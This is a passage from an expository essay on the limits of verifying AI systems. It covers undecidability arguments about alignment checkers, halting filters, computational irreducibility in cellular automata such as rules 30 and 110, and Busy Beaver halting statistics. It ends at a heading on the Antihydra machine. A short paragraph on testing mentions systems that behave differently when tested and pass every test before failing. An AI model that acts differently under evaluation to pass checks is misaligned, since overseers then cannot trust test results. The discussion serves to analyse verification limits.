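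Melo and colleagues stress that this applies to *arbitrary* AI systems, and propose building systems that can be verified instead. A developer would start from a finite set of components proven to have the desired property, and combine them only by operations that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems with the property, though it leaves out many others that have it.

Melo and colleagues also want every system to be certain to halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts because it does a fixed amount of computation for each input. If the input has L bits, a verifier can try all $2^L$ inputs and run the judge on each output. The question is therefore decidable, but checking every input is infeasible for large L. They suggest instead a filter that runs the judge on each output as it is produced and replaces any rejected output with a harmless substitute. The filtered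 system satisfies the judge by construction, but it needs extra computing time and gives some useless answers.

Each call to a language model usually ends because the model's output length is limited. An agent that calls a model repeatedly may never stop, so Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state. In the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), they suggest $2^{80}$ steps as a tractable limit. That seems optimistic, since $2^{80}$ steps at a billion per second take about 38 million years.

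They also write that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. This is true if there are finitely many possible inputs, as in their neural network example, but false for unlimited inputs, as the always-terminating program q shows. They acknowledge that decidability doesn't make a system aligned. The filter is more useful in practice because it checks only the output at hand. But it is only as good as the judge, and writing the judge is probably the harder problem.

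### Does the barrier extend to finite machines?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finite, halting machines don't escape the problem. He uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950: no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. (A structure here is a set of objects with relations among them, such as the memory cells of a computer and their contents over time.)

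The proof encodes halting as a statement about finite structures. For any Turing machine, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run as a grid, with a row for each time step and a column for each tape square. The run must start correctly, follow the machine's rules and end in a halt. Some finite structure satisfies the sentence if and only if the machine halts, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure if and only if the machine runs forever. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would let us confirm, for each machine that runs forever, that it does so, which is impossible.

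Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. He grants that exhaustive search can settle any one fixed configuration, though it can be intractable. He thinks the universal guarantee is needed because a self-modifying system may move to a configuration nobody has checked.

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't rule out Melo and colleagues' approach. "All finite configurations" is an infinite collection because size has no upper limit. A developer who caps the hardware size has a finite number of configurations to check, though that number may be enormous. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also concerns an algorithm that must handle every sentence. A particular design and safety property give one sentence, which someone may be able to prove for all sizes at once. For example, a developer can prove that a filter releases only approved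 outputs on any machine large enough to run it correctly, without checking each machine. Self-modification makes the problem harder if the system may rewrite the filter, but a developer can forbid that.

### How far the replies go

Undecidability theorems rule out a verifier that works for every system, but a developer may still be able to prove what they need to know about their own. Even a single system can raise undecidable questions if it can run other programs. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behavior. If a coding agent runs whatever program a user sends, no algorithm can tell, for every possible message, whether the agent will finish. A time limit on each run removes this particular difficulty.

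Designers also choose what they build, and can refuse to deploy anything they can't verify. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, and doesn't have to classify the rest. This reply is strong for ordinary software but weaker for neural networks, because designers choose a network's structure, input size and step limit, while training sets the weights that determine what it does. The designers' choices can make a question about the network decidable, but answering it may still be infeasible. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites proofs that checking even simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. For one theoretical type of transformer, the kind of network behind most language models,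 checking can take exponential memory. He grants that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems are easier to verify.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) makes a different objection, that Rice's theorem covers what a machine computes, while alignment may also depend on how the machine computes it. A self-driving bus isn't behaving well if it finds the best way to avoid a crash but does so a minute too late, even though a faster bus might compute the same answer. Rice's theorem therefore can't establish that this kind of alignment is undecidable.

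Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but properties outside its scope can still be undecidable because of the halting problem. For any program p, we can write a system that, on an input of length n, runs p for n steps. If p hasn't halted by then, the system answers promptly. Otherwise, it delays until it has missed its deadline. The system therefore meets the deadline on every input if and only if p never halts. So "always answers in time" is undecidable, provided the deadline grows enough with the input to allow time for running p. Fox himself proves that some properties outside the theorem's scope are undecidable, and suspects that containment is one of them.

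A predictor can assign a credence of 0.99 that a system will behave acceptably without proving that it will. It can also be calibrated on a population of systems without deciding every case correctly. But randomness can't turn such judgments into a guarantee for every program. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomized classifier were right with probability at least 2/3 on *every* program, an ordinary algorithm could add up the probabilities of its answers and decide an undecidable question.

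A probabilistic judgment also depends on where the evidence came from. Suppose a system passes 10,000 tests drawn at random from the inputs it will receive in use. If its failure rate were above about 0.03%, it would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least one test. This is useful evidence, but a rate of 0.03% would still mean about 3,000 failures in ten million uses. The inference also doesn't hold if the inputs change or the system behaves differently when tested. Gumbau Mezquita describes a sequence of systems in which each passes every test so far and fails on the next input. Nothing suggests that real systems follow this pattern, but passing the tests can't rule it out.

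No verifier can be right about every AI system and always reach an answer. Any sound verifier will leave some acceptable systems uncertified. If the question is only about what a system does within a time limit, a verifier that is always right will sometimes take about as long as running the system. Großmann's claim that alignment is "not solvable" holds if a solution must include a general guarantee for complex systems under open-ended conditions. The theorems don't show that any particular system is impossible to verify, nor are they evidence that it is misaligned.

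## When a program's result cannot be had faster than by running it

A checker that is right about every program must sometimes work for about as long as the program it checks, but many programs have shortcuts. The formula $n(n+1)/2$, for example, gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to a million without adding them one by one. For other programs, nobody has found a method much faster than running every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram described this lack of a shortcut, called computational irreducibility, in the 1980s. His main examples are cellular automata, which are among the simplest programs that seem to be irreducible.

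### Elementary cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is an endless row of cells, each either live (1) or dead (0). All cells update at once at every step, and a cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbors. A rule lists the new state for each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Reading a rule's list as a binary number gives the rule's number.

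| Left, center, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under rule 90, for example, a cell becomes live if exactly one of its two neighbors was live. If the row starts with a single live cell, the pattern can spread one cell on each side at every step, so running a rule for $t$ steps takes about $t^2$ cell updates.

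### A shortcut for rule 90

From a single live cell, the first four rows of rule 90 are 1, then 101, then 10001, then 1010101. Each new cell is the sum of its two neighbors, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. Pascal's triangle has the same structure, since each number in it is the sum of the two above. Rule 90 therefore draws Pascal's triangle with 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, leaving a dead cell between neighboring entries. At step t, the cell x places to the right of the start has the state

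$$a_t(x) = \binom{t}{(t+x)/2} \bmod 2$$

if $t + x$ is even and x lies between $-t$ and $t$. Otherwise it is dead.

Only the parity of these binomial coefficients matters, and a theorem of Édouard Lucas gives it without computing the coefficients themselves, which are enormous for large t. The coefficient $\binom{t}{k}$ is odd exactly when every binary digit that is 1 in k is also 1 in t. At step 13 (1101 in binary), the cell three places left of the start has k = 5 (0101), so it is live, while the cell one place left has k = 6 (0110), so it is dead.

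The same test works at step 1,000,000. Simulation would take about a trillion cell updates, while the test compares two 20-digit binary numbers. The binary form of a million has seven 1s, so $2^7 = 128$ of the two million cells in that row are live.

Shortcuts of this kind can work from any starting row, not only from a single cell. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives one for rule 102, under which a cell's new state is the sum of its own state and its right neighbor's, again with 1 + 1 = 0. After $2^n$ steps, a cell's state is the sum of its own starting state and that of the cell $2^n$ places to its right, because all other contributions cancel. One addition therefore gives a cell's state after 1,024 steps, where direct simulation would take 524,800 updates.

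### The center column of rule 30

Rule 30's table differs from rule 90's in only two entries. From a single live cell, rule 90's center column is 1 followed by 0s forever, while rule 30's begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and has no known pattern. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column. Does it ever become periodic? Are 0s and 1s equally common in the long run? Does finding the nth cell take work at least proportional to n? Simulation takes about $n^2$ updates, and Wolfram knew of no method whose work grows as a smaller power of n.

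If the column became periodic, dividing n by the period and looking up the remainder would be an easy shortcut to the answer. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proved that the column never becomes constant, but as of September 2026 nobody had ruled out longer periods.

Other parts of the rule 30 pattern have shortcuts. The cells on the eighth diagonal from the right edge repeat every 32 steps, and *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives a formula for them that needs only three tests like the one for rule 90. This doesn't help with the center column, because its nth cell lies on about the nth diagonal. Nersissian proved that the periods of these diagonals grow without limit, so longer runs keep requiring new formulas, and constructing them takes work too. Wolfram wrote in *A New Kind of Science*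 (2002) that some formula for an automaton's outcome always exists, but that it makes the automaton reducible only if it is simple and easy to evaluate.

### Making the idea exact

Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* informally defines a system as irreducible if nobody can predict it without going through almost as many steps of computation as the system itself. But the number of steps depends on the machine, and for any single n the fastest program just prints the stored answer. An exact definition therefore has to fix a type of machine and require one program that works for every n.

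Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, build such a definition in three stages:

1. A simulator is a Turing machine that, given n, computes row n of the automaton and writes out all the earlier rows in order on the way. Let T(n) be the time the most efficient simulator takes, ignoring constant factors.
2. An approximate simulator also computes row n, but on the way it may write other data $r_1, r_2, \dots$ in place of the rows. One fixed program must be able to turn each $r_i$ into row i, in a time that becomes negligible compared with the simulator's average time per row, T(n)/n.
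3. The automaton is irreducible if every program that computes row n for all n is an approximate simulator.

They then prove that no program can be faster than the simulation of an irreducible automaton by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes every row is, by the definition, an approximate simulator, so adding the conversion of each $r_i$ into row i makes it a true simulator. A true simulator can't be much faster than the most efficient one, and the conversions take negligible time compared with T(n), so the original program can't be much faster either.

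The definition adds a condition on the path a computation takes, while Wolfram's wording mainly concerns the number of steps. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) explains why the two differ. Computing n! seems to take about n multiplications, but a program can do them in any order and need not compute the smaller factorials along the way. This computation might therefore be impossible to speed up and still not be irreducible under the definition.

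Zwirn and Delahaye listed candidates for their definition, including rule 30, rule 110 and the powers of two written in decimal, but did not prove that any particular automaton or function meets it. By their theorem, the powers of two are reducible. Writing out every power up to $2^n$ takes a number of digits proportional to $n^2$, but a program can reach $2^n$ by repeated squaring, with about $\log n$ multiplications. With a fast multiplication method, its total time grows only slightly faster than $n$.

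### What has been proved

Some computations provably have no large shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem shows that a somewhat longer time limit always lets machines solve problems they couldn't solve before. In the version Zwirn and Delahaye cite, some problems with inputs of length $n$ can be solved in about $n^2 \log^2 n$ steps but not in $n^2$. The proof is the diagonal argument again, with a time limit. Zwirn and Delahaye also conclude that a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, can't be sped up by more than a factor of about $\log^2 n$, so there is no general accelerator for programs.

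The problems in this proof were constructed only to rule out faster programs, and the theorem doesn't tell us whether rule 30 is irreducible. More is known about rule 110. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation from a suitable starting row. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting it is P-complete. This means that every problem solvable in polynomial time (a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the input's length) can be efficiently translated into a question about the state of a rule 110 cell after a given number of steps. If many processors working in parallel could find that state very quickly, they could also solve all these problems very quickly, which most complexity theorists doubt.

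Because rule 110 can run other programs with only a polynomial slowdown, the time hierarchy theorem also rules out a method for predicting it that is as fast as rule 90's and works for every starting row. Such a method would turn exponentially long computations into short ones. The theorem does not rule out smaller savings, such as a method that takes $t^{1.5}$ steps where simulation takes $t^2$.

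Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), treat rule 110 as proven irreducible because it is universal. Zwirn and Delahaye more cautiously consider it only a candidate, which seems right. Universality means that some starting rows encode hard computations, but, as Wolfram points out, it doesn't show how hard any particular row is. He also notes in *A New Kind of Science* that when a rule 110 pattern contains only a few well-separated moving structures, it is easy to skip ahead a limited number of steps.

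### Why irreducibility is usually a conjecture

Proving that rule 30 is irreducible would require showing that no program can find its rows faster than running the rule, including programs that use mathematics nobody has thought of yet. Mathematicians have few tools for this. According to Wolfram, almost all the known lower bounds on explicit computations are weak and rest on arguments such as the fact that a program must at least read the digits of its input n.

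The evidence for rule 30 is therefore mostly that people have looked for shortcuts and failed. Wolfram tried many statistical tests and a neural network on the center column, without success. But complicated patterns can have shortcuts. The powers of 3, written in base 6 one below another, form a complicated pattern that a cellular automaton can generate row by row, yet repeated squaring computes the nth row quickly. Until the 1990s, people assumed that nobody could compute the nth digit of pi without computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to skip them, although the work still grows at least in proportion to n.

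Wolfram strongly suspects that rule 30 is irreducible. That is a reasonable view, but it is itself a credence about an unproved mathematical claim.

### Expensive is not the same as undecidable

Rule 30's state at step t is always computable, even if the computation needs more time or memory than we have. Questions with no time limit, such as whether a given pattern will ever appear, can be undecidable. For a universal rule like Rule 110, no algorithm answers all such questions correctly.

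Undecidability and computational irreducibility can each occur without the other. The problems in the time hierarchy theorem have no large shortcut, but they are decidable, because a program solves each of them within a known time. The always-terminating program q described earlier, which reports whether another program p has halted within a given number of steps, can be undecidable in its long-run behavior and still have a large shortcut. If q reports at step t on only the first $\log_2 t$ steps of p, finding its answer at step one billion takes about 30 steps of p, but no algorithm can tell for every p whether the answer will ever change.

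In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld use "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably because they define irreducibility by what happens as time goes to infinity, a choice they call makeshift. The distinction matters to someone who needs an answer about step t, because enough computing power will eventually settle a question that only takes a lot of computation.

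### Predicting a simpler version of the process

People rarely need the state of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether an automaton that is hard to predict in detail might have a simpler description that is easy to predict. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block by a single coarse cell, using a fixed translation P that discards some information. The coarse cells must then follow a rule of their own. If f is the original rule and g the coarse one, the condition is

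$$P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a)) \quad \text{for every starting row } a .$$

Running the original rule for N steps and then simplifying must give the same row as simplifying first and then running the coarse rule for one step. For a given N and P, a computer can check this by going through every set of three neighboring blocks. If two sets simplify to the same result, their middle blocks must also simplify to the same result after N steps of the original rule.

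Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random, but three live cells in a row can arise only from five live cells in a row at the previous step, and so only from nine in a row three steps earlier. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and made a coarse cell live only if all three were live. A coarse cell is then live exactly when it and both its neighbors were live at the previous coarse step, which is rule 128. This makes one feature predictable forever. If the longest live run in a finite starting pattern has 101 cells, then from step 50 onward no three neighboring cells will be live together.

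They managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants made by swapping left with right, live with dead, or both. Most of these look random, but rule 154 and its variants behave simply, so failing to coarse-grain a rule isn't good evidence that it is irreducible. In the longer paper, they suspect they failed only because they lacked the computing power to try larger blocks.

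The universal rule 110 was among the 240. With blocks of five cells, they translated 01010 to a live cell and every other block to a dead one. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so the coarse row is empty after one step and stays empty. This prediction about a universal automaton is correct but not very informative. With blocks of 12 cells, they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 block states by merging, but this dropped only details that make no difference later, so the coarse automaton was as complex as the original.

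Some of the coarse rules are trivial and others are no simpler than the original, so the figure of 240 overstates how much anyone can usefully predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld constructed an automaton that illustrates the main point better. Each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The digits are easy to predict, even though the letters can carry out any computation.

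### Different credences about one run

Suppose the letters follow rule 30 instead, starting from a single live cell, and the longest live run in the starting digits is 101 cells. Someone who can't run the simulation that far is asked for the center cell's letter and digit at step two billion. A credence of 0.5 is sensible for the letter, since nobody knows a quick rule that does better. The right credence that the digit is "live" is 0, because every live run has died out under rule 128 by step 51. A predictor that gave these answers for many late steps would have a Brier score of 0.25 on the letters and 0 on the digits.

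Statistical features of rule 30 are also much easier to predict than single cells, even though Israeli and Goldenfeld couldn't coarse-grain it. Wolfram counted 500,025,038 live cells among the first billion in the center column. That is about 25,000 more than half, and the number of heads in a billion fair coin tosses would typically differ from half by about 16,000. So it is reasonable to be nearly certain that between 49.9% and 50.1% of the next billion cells are live.

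If the cells behaved like coin tosses, the chance of falling outside that range would be negligible. Almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the column keeps behaving as it has so far. Wolfram found a four-color automaton whose center column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays constant for at least a million. A credence of 0.999 for rule 30 allows for some such surprise, which the coin-toss calculation leaves out.

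Whether a program halts can be easier to predict than what it prints. A program that runs rule 30 for $10^{15}$ steps and prints the center cell will certainly halt, because its number of steps is fixed, but the sensible credence that it prints 1 is 0.5.

Another program halts when the center column first contains 22 live cells in a row. We know it halts because Wolfram found every possible block of 22 cells within the first 58,671,803 steps. If the program instead requires 200 live cells in a row, nobody has proved that it halts. If the column behaves like coin tosses, the program will eventually halt, but it would take around $2^{201}$ steps, far too many to run.

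## How the chance of halting changes as a program keeps running

Someone who knows only which population a program came from should start from the base rate, the share of that population that halts. Each step the program runs without halting is some evidence that it never will, because the halting programs stop over time and the others keep running. The strength of this evidence depends on how quickly the halting programs stop.

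### Updating the base rate

Let h be the share of the population that ever halts, and let S(T) be the share of those halting programs that are still running after T steps. After T steps, a share hS(T) of the population is still running and will halt later. The share 1 − h that never halts is still running too. The chance that a surviving program will eventually halt is therefore

$$P(\text{halts} \mid \text{still running after } T \text{ steps}) = \frac{h\,S(T)}{h\,S(T) + 1 - h}.$$

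The odds that a program will eventually halt start at h to 1 − h. If the program is still running after T steps, these odds are multiplied by S(T). S(T) never rises as T grows, so the chance of halting never rises either.

*Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (Calude and Stay) tabulates a toy machine with eight programs. Six of them halt, after 1, 1, 8, 14, 15 and 16 steps, and two run forever. The chance of halting is 6/8 at the start. After 5 steps, four of the six halting programs are still running, so S(5) is 4/6 and the formula gives 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. The chance falls to 1/3 after 15 steps and 0 after 16.

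### A census of five-state machines

To use the formula exactly, we need to know which programs in the population never halt. For five-state Turing machines started on a blank tape, this has been known since 2024. S(T) reaches zero at step BB(5), the longest run of any five-state machine that halts. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1989 that halts after 47,176,870 steps. An online collaboration completed a proof that no five-state machine that halts runs longer, and checked it with the proof assistant Coq (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*).

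There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the rule table of a five-state machine, but most of them differ only in rules the machine never uses. The collaboration therefore built the tables as the machines ran. It started with an empty table, and a machine halted when it reached a missing rule. The collaboration then made and ran a copy for each way of filling in that rule, counting copies that differed only in the names of their states as one. If a machine never reached a missing rule, one entry could stand for every way of completing its table. The list also omits mirror images, as well as full tables, which never halt because they have no missing rule.

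This left 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt, so h is 26.7%. The corresponding shares for two, three and four states are 31%, 33% and 29%. The proof used successive step limits of 130, 4,100 and 47,176,870, and the number of machines that halted within each one gives S(T) at those points:

| Steps survived | Halting machines still running | S(T) | Chance of eventually halting |
|---|---|---|---|
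| 0 | 48,379,894 | 1 | 26.7% |
| 130 | 12,459 | 0.00026 | 1 in 10,700 |
| 4,100 | 183 | 0.0000038 | 1 in 727,000 |
| 47,176,869 | 1 | 0.00000002 | 1 in 133 million |
| 47,176,870 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last zero is exact. The converging predictor described earlier, which gives credence $1/(t+2)$ after t steps, would still give about 1 in 4,100 after 4,100 steps, about 177 times too high for this population.

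The runtimes also have a long tail. If S(T) kept falling at the average rate of the first 130 steps, it would be about $10^{-113}$ at step 4,100. In fact, 183 machines that eventually halt were still running at that step. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) assumed an exponential law for five-state machines, which also underestimated long runtimes. The law put the share of halting machines that run past 500 steps at about $6 \times 10^{-173}$, which makes even one practically impossible, but 50 of the 12.3 billion machines sampled and run for up to 5,000 steps halted after step 500.

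### How the collaboration proved that machines never halt

About 95.5% of the non-halting machines in the census end in a loop. Some return to an earlier configuration, while others repeat the same pattern as they move along the tape, like the marching machine in the first example.

For nearly all the rest, the collaboration used coarser descriptions, much like the odd-or-even analyzer described earlier. It looked for a set of configurations with three properties:

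1. The starting configuration is in the set.
2. One step from any configuration in the set leads to another configuration in the set.
3. No configuration in the set halts.

A machine with such a set can never halt. For the marching machine, one such set contains every configuration in which the machine is on a blank square with only blanks to its right. The set can be much simpler than an exact description of the run because it may include many configurations the machine never reaches. Methods of this kind settled about six million machines.

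Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, and 24 others reduced to machines already settled by these methods. One of the thirteen loops only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps, so step-by-step simulation would not have found the loop. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

### Knowing more than the running time

The chances in the table are right for someone who knows only how long a machine has run. If they also test for loops, and the test misses a share D of the non-halting machines, 1 − h in the formula becomes (1 − h)D.

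In the census, the first loop test covered 130 steps and detected all but 4.6% of the non-halting machines. A machine still running after 130 steps has about a 1 in 10,700 chance of halting, which rises to about 1 in 487 if the test detects no loop. After all the general-purpose tests, 8,252 machines were left, including the 183 late halters, so a machine from this group has about a 1 in 45 chance of halting.

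The chance of halting can therefore rise as an investigation goes on, even though more steps without halting can only lower it on their own. A million steps without halting may be very weak evidence that a machine never halts if it was chosen for study because every simple attempt to prove it runs forever had failed. We can't calculate the corresponding chance exactly for six-state machines, since bbchallenge's *BB6 holdouts 1104.txt* (2026) lists 1,104 machines still unresolved in April.

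### Calude and Stay's time bound

A census requires a correct answer for every machine, so nobody can make one for all programs. Calude and Stay tried to find a time limit without one. They consider programs of N bits on a universal machine and assume a probability distribution $\rho$ over running times. The distribution must be computable, and an algorithm must be able to find how far out one has to go before the remaining probability is as small as required. For any k, one can then compute a time T with

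$$\sum_{i \ge T} \rho(i) < 2^{-k}.$$

They conclude that a program still running at time T has a probability below $2^{-k}$ of ever halting. Setting k = 20 and computing the corresponding T gives a bound of one in a million.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution of running times. Valmari (2013) explains in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* that few halting programs run past T in this model because the chosen weights make times past T rare. With Calude and Stay's example distribution, T only has to exceed k by a constant that depends on the machine, so every further step halves the bound. In the five-state census, the number of machines still running that would later halt halved only about six times between steps 130 and 4,100. The census uses a different kind of machine and doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows how far an assumed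 distribution can be from real running times.

No choice of distribution can fix this for all programs. Suppose an algorithm could find, for every N and k, a time after which fewer than $2^{-k}$ of all N-bit programs will still halt. For k = N, fewer than one of the $2^N$ programs would halt after that time, so none would. We could then solve the halting problem by running each program until that time, which is impossible. The theorem's probability therefore can't be the actual share of programs that halt late.

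Bienvenu and colleagues worked out the actual wait for optimal languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than in any other language. BB(n) is the longest run of any halting program of up to n bits. It takes about BB(k) steps until the programs that are still running but will eventually halt make up only a share $2^{-k}$ of all programs of up to n bits. The correction to k is at most roughly logarithmic in n. After BB(n/2) steps, about $2^{n/2}$ of the halting programs are still running. So most programs stop quickly or never halt, but "quickly" here can mean a busy beaver number of steps.

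Calude and Stay also give an argument that doesn't assume a distribution. If an N-bit program halts at step t, the program is a short description of t, because running it and counting the steps gives t. Most large numbers have no description much shorter than their digits. So a program still running after $2^{2N}$ steps, up to a constant factor, can stop only at one of the unusual numbers that have a much shorter description, and these become rarer as the numbers grow.

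This is correct, but it concerns the share of *times* at which a program could stop. For a fixed N, simple counting gives a similar result, since $2^N$ programs have at most $2^N$ stopping times. Neither result limits the share of programs that stop late, because any number of them could stop at the same rare times.

Calude and Stay acknowledge that the threshold can be too large to reach in practice. A version of the Goldbach program took 3,484 bits on one universal machine, so its threshold would be more than $10^{2000}$ steps. They also point out that a universal machine could be designed to run this search as its one-bit program, which would make the threshold very small without providing any evidence about the conjecture. They recommend an "honest" machine, one that doesn't overcount or undercount steps, but they don't define honesty exactly.

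In *Asymptotic behavior and halting probability of Turing Machines*, D'Abramo uses a Bayesian argument to show that, under some general conditions, the probability of halting falls below any chosen threshold after a long enough running time. For a fixed population, such a time must exist because S(T) tends to zero, but it is difficult to find.

*Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity* (2021) describes an alternative, which is to fit a model of the halting probability to the measured running times of a finite set of programs. This is more sensible than assuming a distribution, but a sample contains little information about very long running times. A random sample of 10,000 halting machines from the five-state census would contain two or three that run past step 130, and would have only about a 4% chance of containing one that runs past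 step 4,100.

### Machines that fall off the tape

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proves the result mentioned earlier, that with one-sided tapes, an efficient algorithm can decide halting for a share of n-state machines that tends to 1 as n grows. The proof needs no assumption about running times. Each machine starts on the leftmost square, and if it tries to move left from there, it falls off the tape and the computation ends without officially halting.

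The algorithm runs a machine for at most n steps. It answers if the machine halts or falls off before repeating a state, and otherwise gives no answer. The proof that it nearly always answers goes as follows:

1. Choose a number of steps k. If n is much larger than k, a random machine will almost certainly enter a new state at each of its first k steps.
2. Nothing about a new state's rules has been fixed yet, so half of the possible rules move left and half move right. The machine's position therefore behaves like a random walk.
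3. By a theorem of George Pólya, a random walk that starts at the left end will eventually step off it with probability 1. A large enough k makes the probability of doing so within k steps as close to 1 as required.
4. For this k, choose n large enough that repeated states are rare.

The chance that a machine falls off before repeating a state approaches 1 slowly as the number of states grows. Combining the chances in steps 1 and 2 gives a rough estimate of 85% for machines with 1,000 states and 99% for machines with tens of millions of states.

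The algorithm succeeds because almost all of these machines fall off the tape before doing anything interesting. It has no special ability to analyze a machine that stays on the tape. Even the base rate depends on whether falling off is counted as halting. As n grows, h tends to 1 if it is and to 0 if it isn't.

Hamkins and Miasnikov call it unsatisfactory that the result depends on the type of tape, and they leave the two-sided case open. They show only that an easy test also settles whether a fixed share of machines with two-sided tapes halt. The probability that a random table in their format has no rule leading to the halt state tends to $1/e^2$, or about 13.5%, and a machine without such a rule can't halt.

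### The share depends on how programs are written

That 13.5% also depends on the format of the rule table. Hamkins and Miasnikov allow 24 entries for each rule of a five-state machine, four of which lead to the halt state, so a random table has no halting rule with probability $(20/24)^{10}$, or 16%. Blanchard and colleagues allow the same 20 ordinary entries but only one way to halt, an empty entry, so the probability is $(20/21)^{10}$, or 61%. Machines can do the same things in both formats, but the share that never halts because it has no halting rule is almost four times as large in the second.

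For the same reason, the census figure of 26.7% isn't the chance that a randomly filled table halts. In the format of Blanchard and colleagues, one table in 21 (4.8%) has an empty first entry and halts at once, but the census counts all these tables as a single machine.

Valmari describes several results in this area as "an anomaly stealing the result", meaning that a theorem holds for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of halting. He counts falling off the tape as one such anomaly. To illustrate another, he invents a language called SpaciousC++, which runs a program as ordinary C++ if the first half of its text is spaces and otherwise halts at once. Adding enough spaces to the start of any C++ program makes it run in SpaciousC++. But almost every long SpaciousC++ program halts immediately, so a trivial tester is right almost every time.

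Ordinary C++ has similar problems. Valmari proves that almost no long random text is a valid C++ program, so a tester that counts compilation errors as non-halting would seem almost perfect. Almost all long valid programs contain comments, which lengthen the text without changing what the program does.

He therefore excludes comments and looks at pairs of a C++ program and an input file, assuming unlimited memory. For any tester that never answers wrongly but may answer "I don't know", the share of pairs it leaves undecided stays above some positive constant at all large sizes. To prove this for the halting pairs, he builds a program P for a given tester:

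1. P reads its input as a number x, which serves as a guess at how many halting pairs of size n the tester leaves undecided. Here n is the combined size of P and its input.
2. P counts the pairs of size n for which the tester answers "yes", adds x, and runs all pairs of size n in parallel until that many have halted.
3. One of these pairs is P with the input x. If the guess were right, P would halt, but only after its own simulated run had finished inside it. That is impossible, so every guess is wrong.
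4. An input of m bytes can express every number below $256^m$, so the tester must leave at least $256^m$ halting pairs undecided.

The theorem guarantees only a very small share of hard cases among all pairs. If P takes 1,000 bytes, the guaranteed share is about $10^{-2411}$. The true share may be much larger, but the theorem doesn't show that hard cases are common.

Bienvenu and colleagues avoid most of the anomalies by considering only optimal languages, which rules out wasteful formats such as SpaciousC++. They show that even in an optimal language, any algorithm that estimates the base rate of halting, meaning the share of programs of up to n bits that halt, will be off by more than some fixed amount for all but finitely many n. That amount may be small, and a rough estimate can still be useful.

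### Programs that people write

These populations provide very little evidence of how often ordinary software halts. People write programs for a purpose, test them, and usually fix or discard the ones that hang by accident. Some programs are also meant to run for a long time. A five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps has no chance of halting, and at a billion steps per second it would reach that point in about a twentieth of a second. Many useful programs, by contrast, run for hours and then finish.

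The formula still applies if h and S(T) come from a suitable population. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of the overnight jobs on a company's computers eventually finish. Of those that finish, 20% take more than an hour, 1% take more than a day and 0.05% take more than a week. A job still running after an hour has a 95% chance of finishing. After a day the chance is about 50%, and after a week it is about 5%. This population should exclude web servers, which are meant to keep running, because including them would make every long-running job seem very unlikely to finish.

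The company's records would give better estimates than any theorem about random programs, although we can't tell from them whether jobs that someone stopped early would have finished. Details of the particular job can matter even more. If its log shows that it has completed 900 of 1,000 similar rounds at a steady pace, it will very probably finish, even if it has run for a week.

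## Estimating a program's behavior by treating its steps as random

Sometimes researchers know exactly which rule a program follows but still can't tell whether it will ever halt. They can then treat the part they can't predict as random and calculate the chance that the program halts. Unlike a base rate or a running time, this estimate takes into account what the particular program does. The best-known program analyzed this way is a six-state Turing machine called Antihydra.

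### Antihydra's rule

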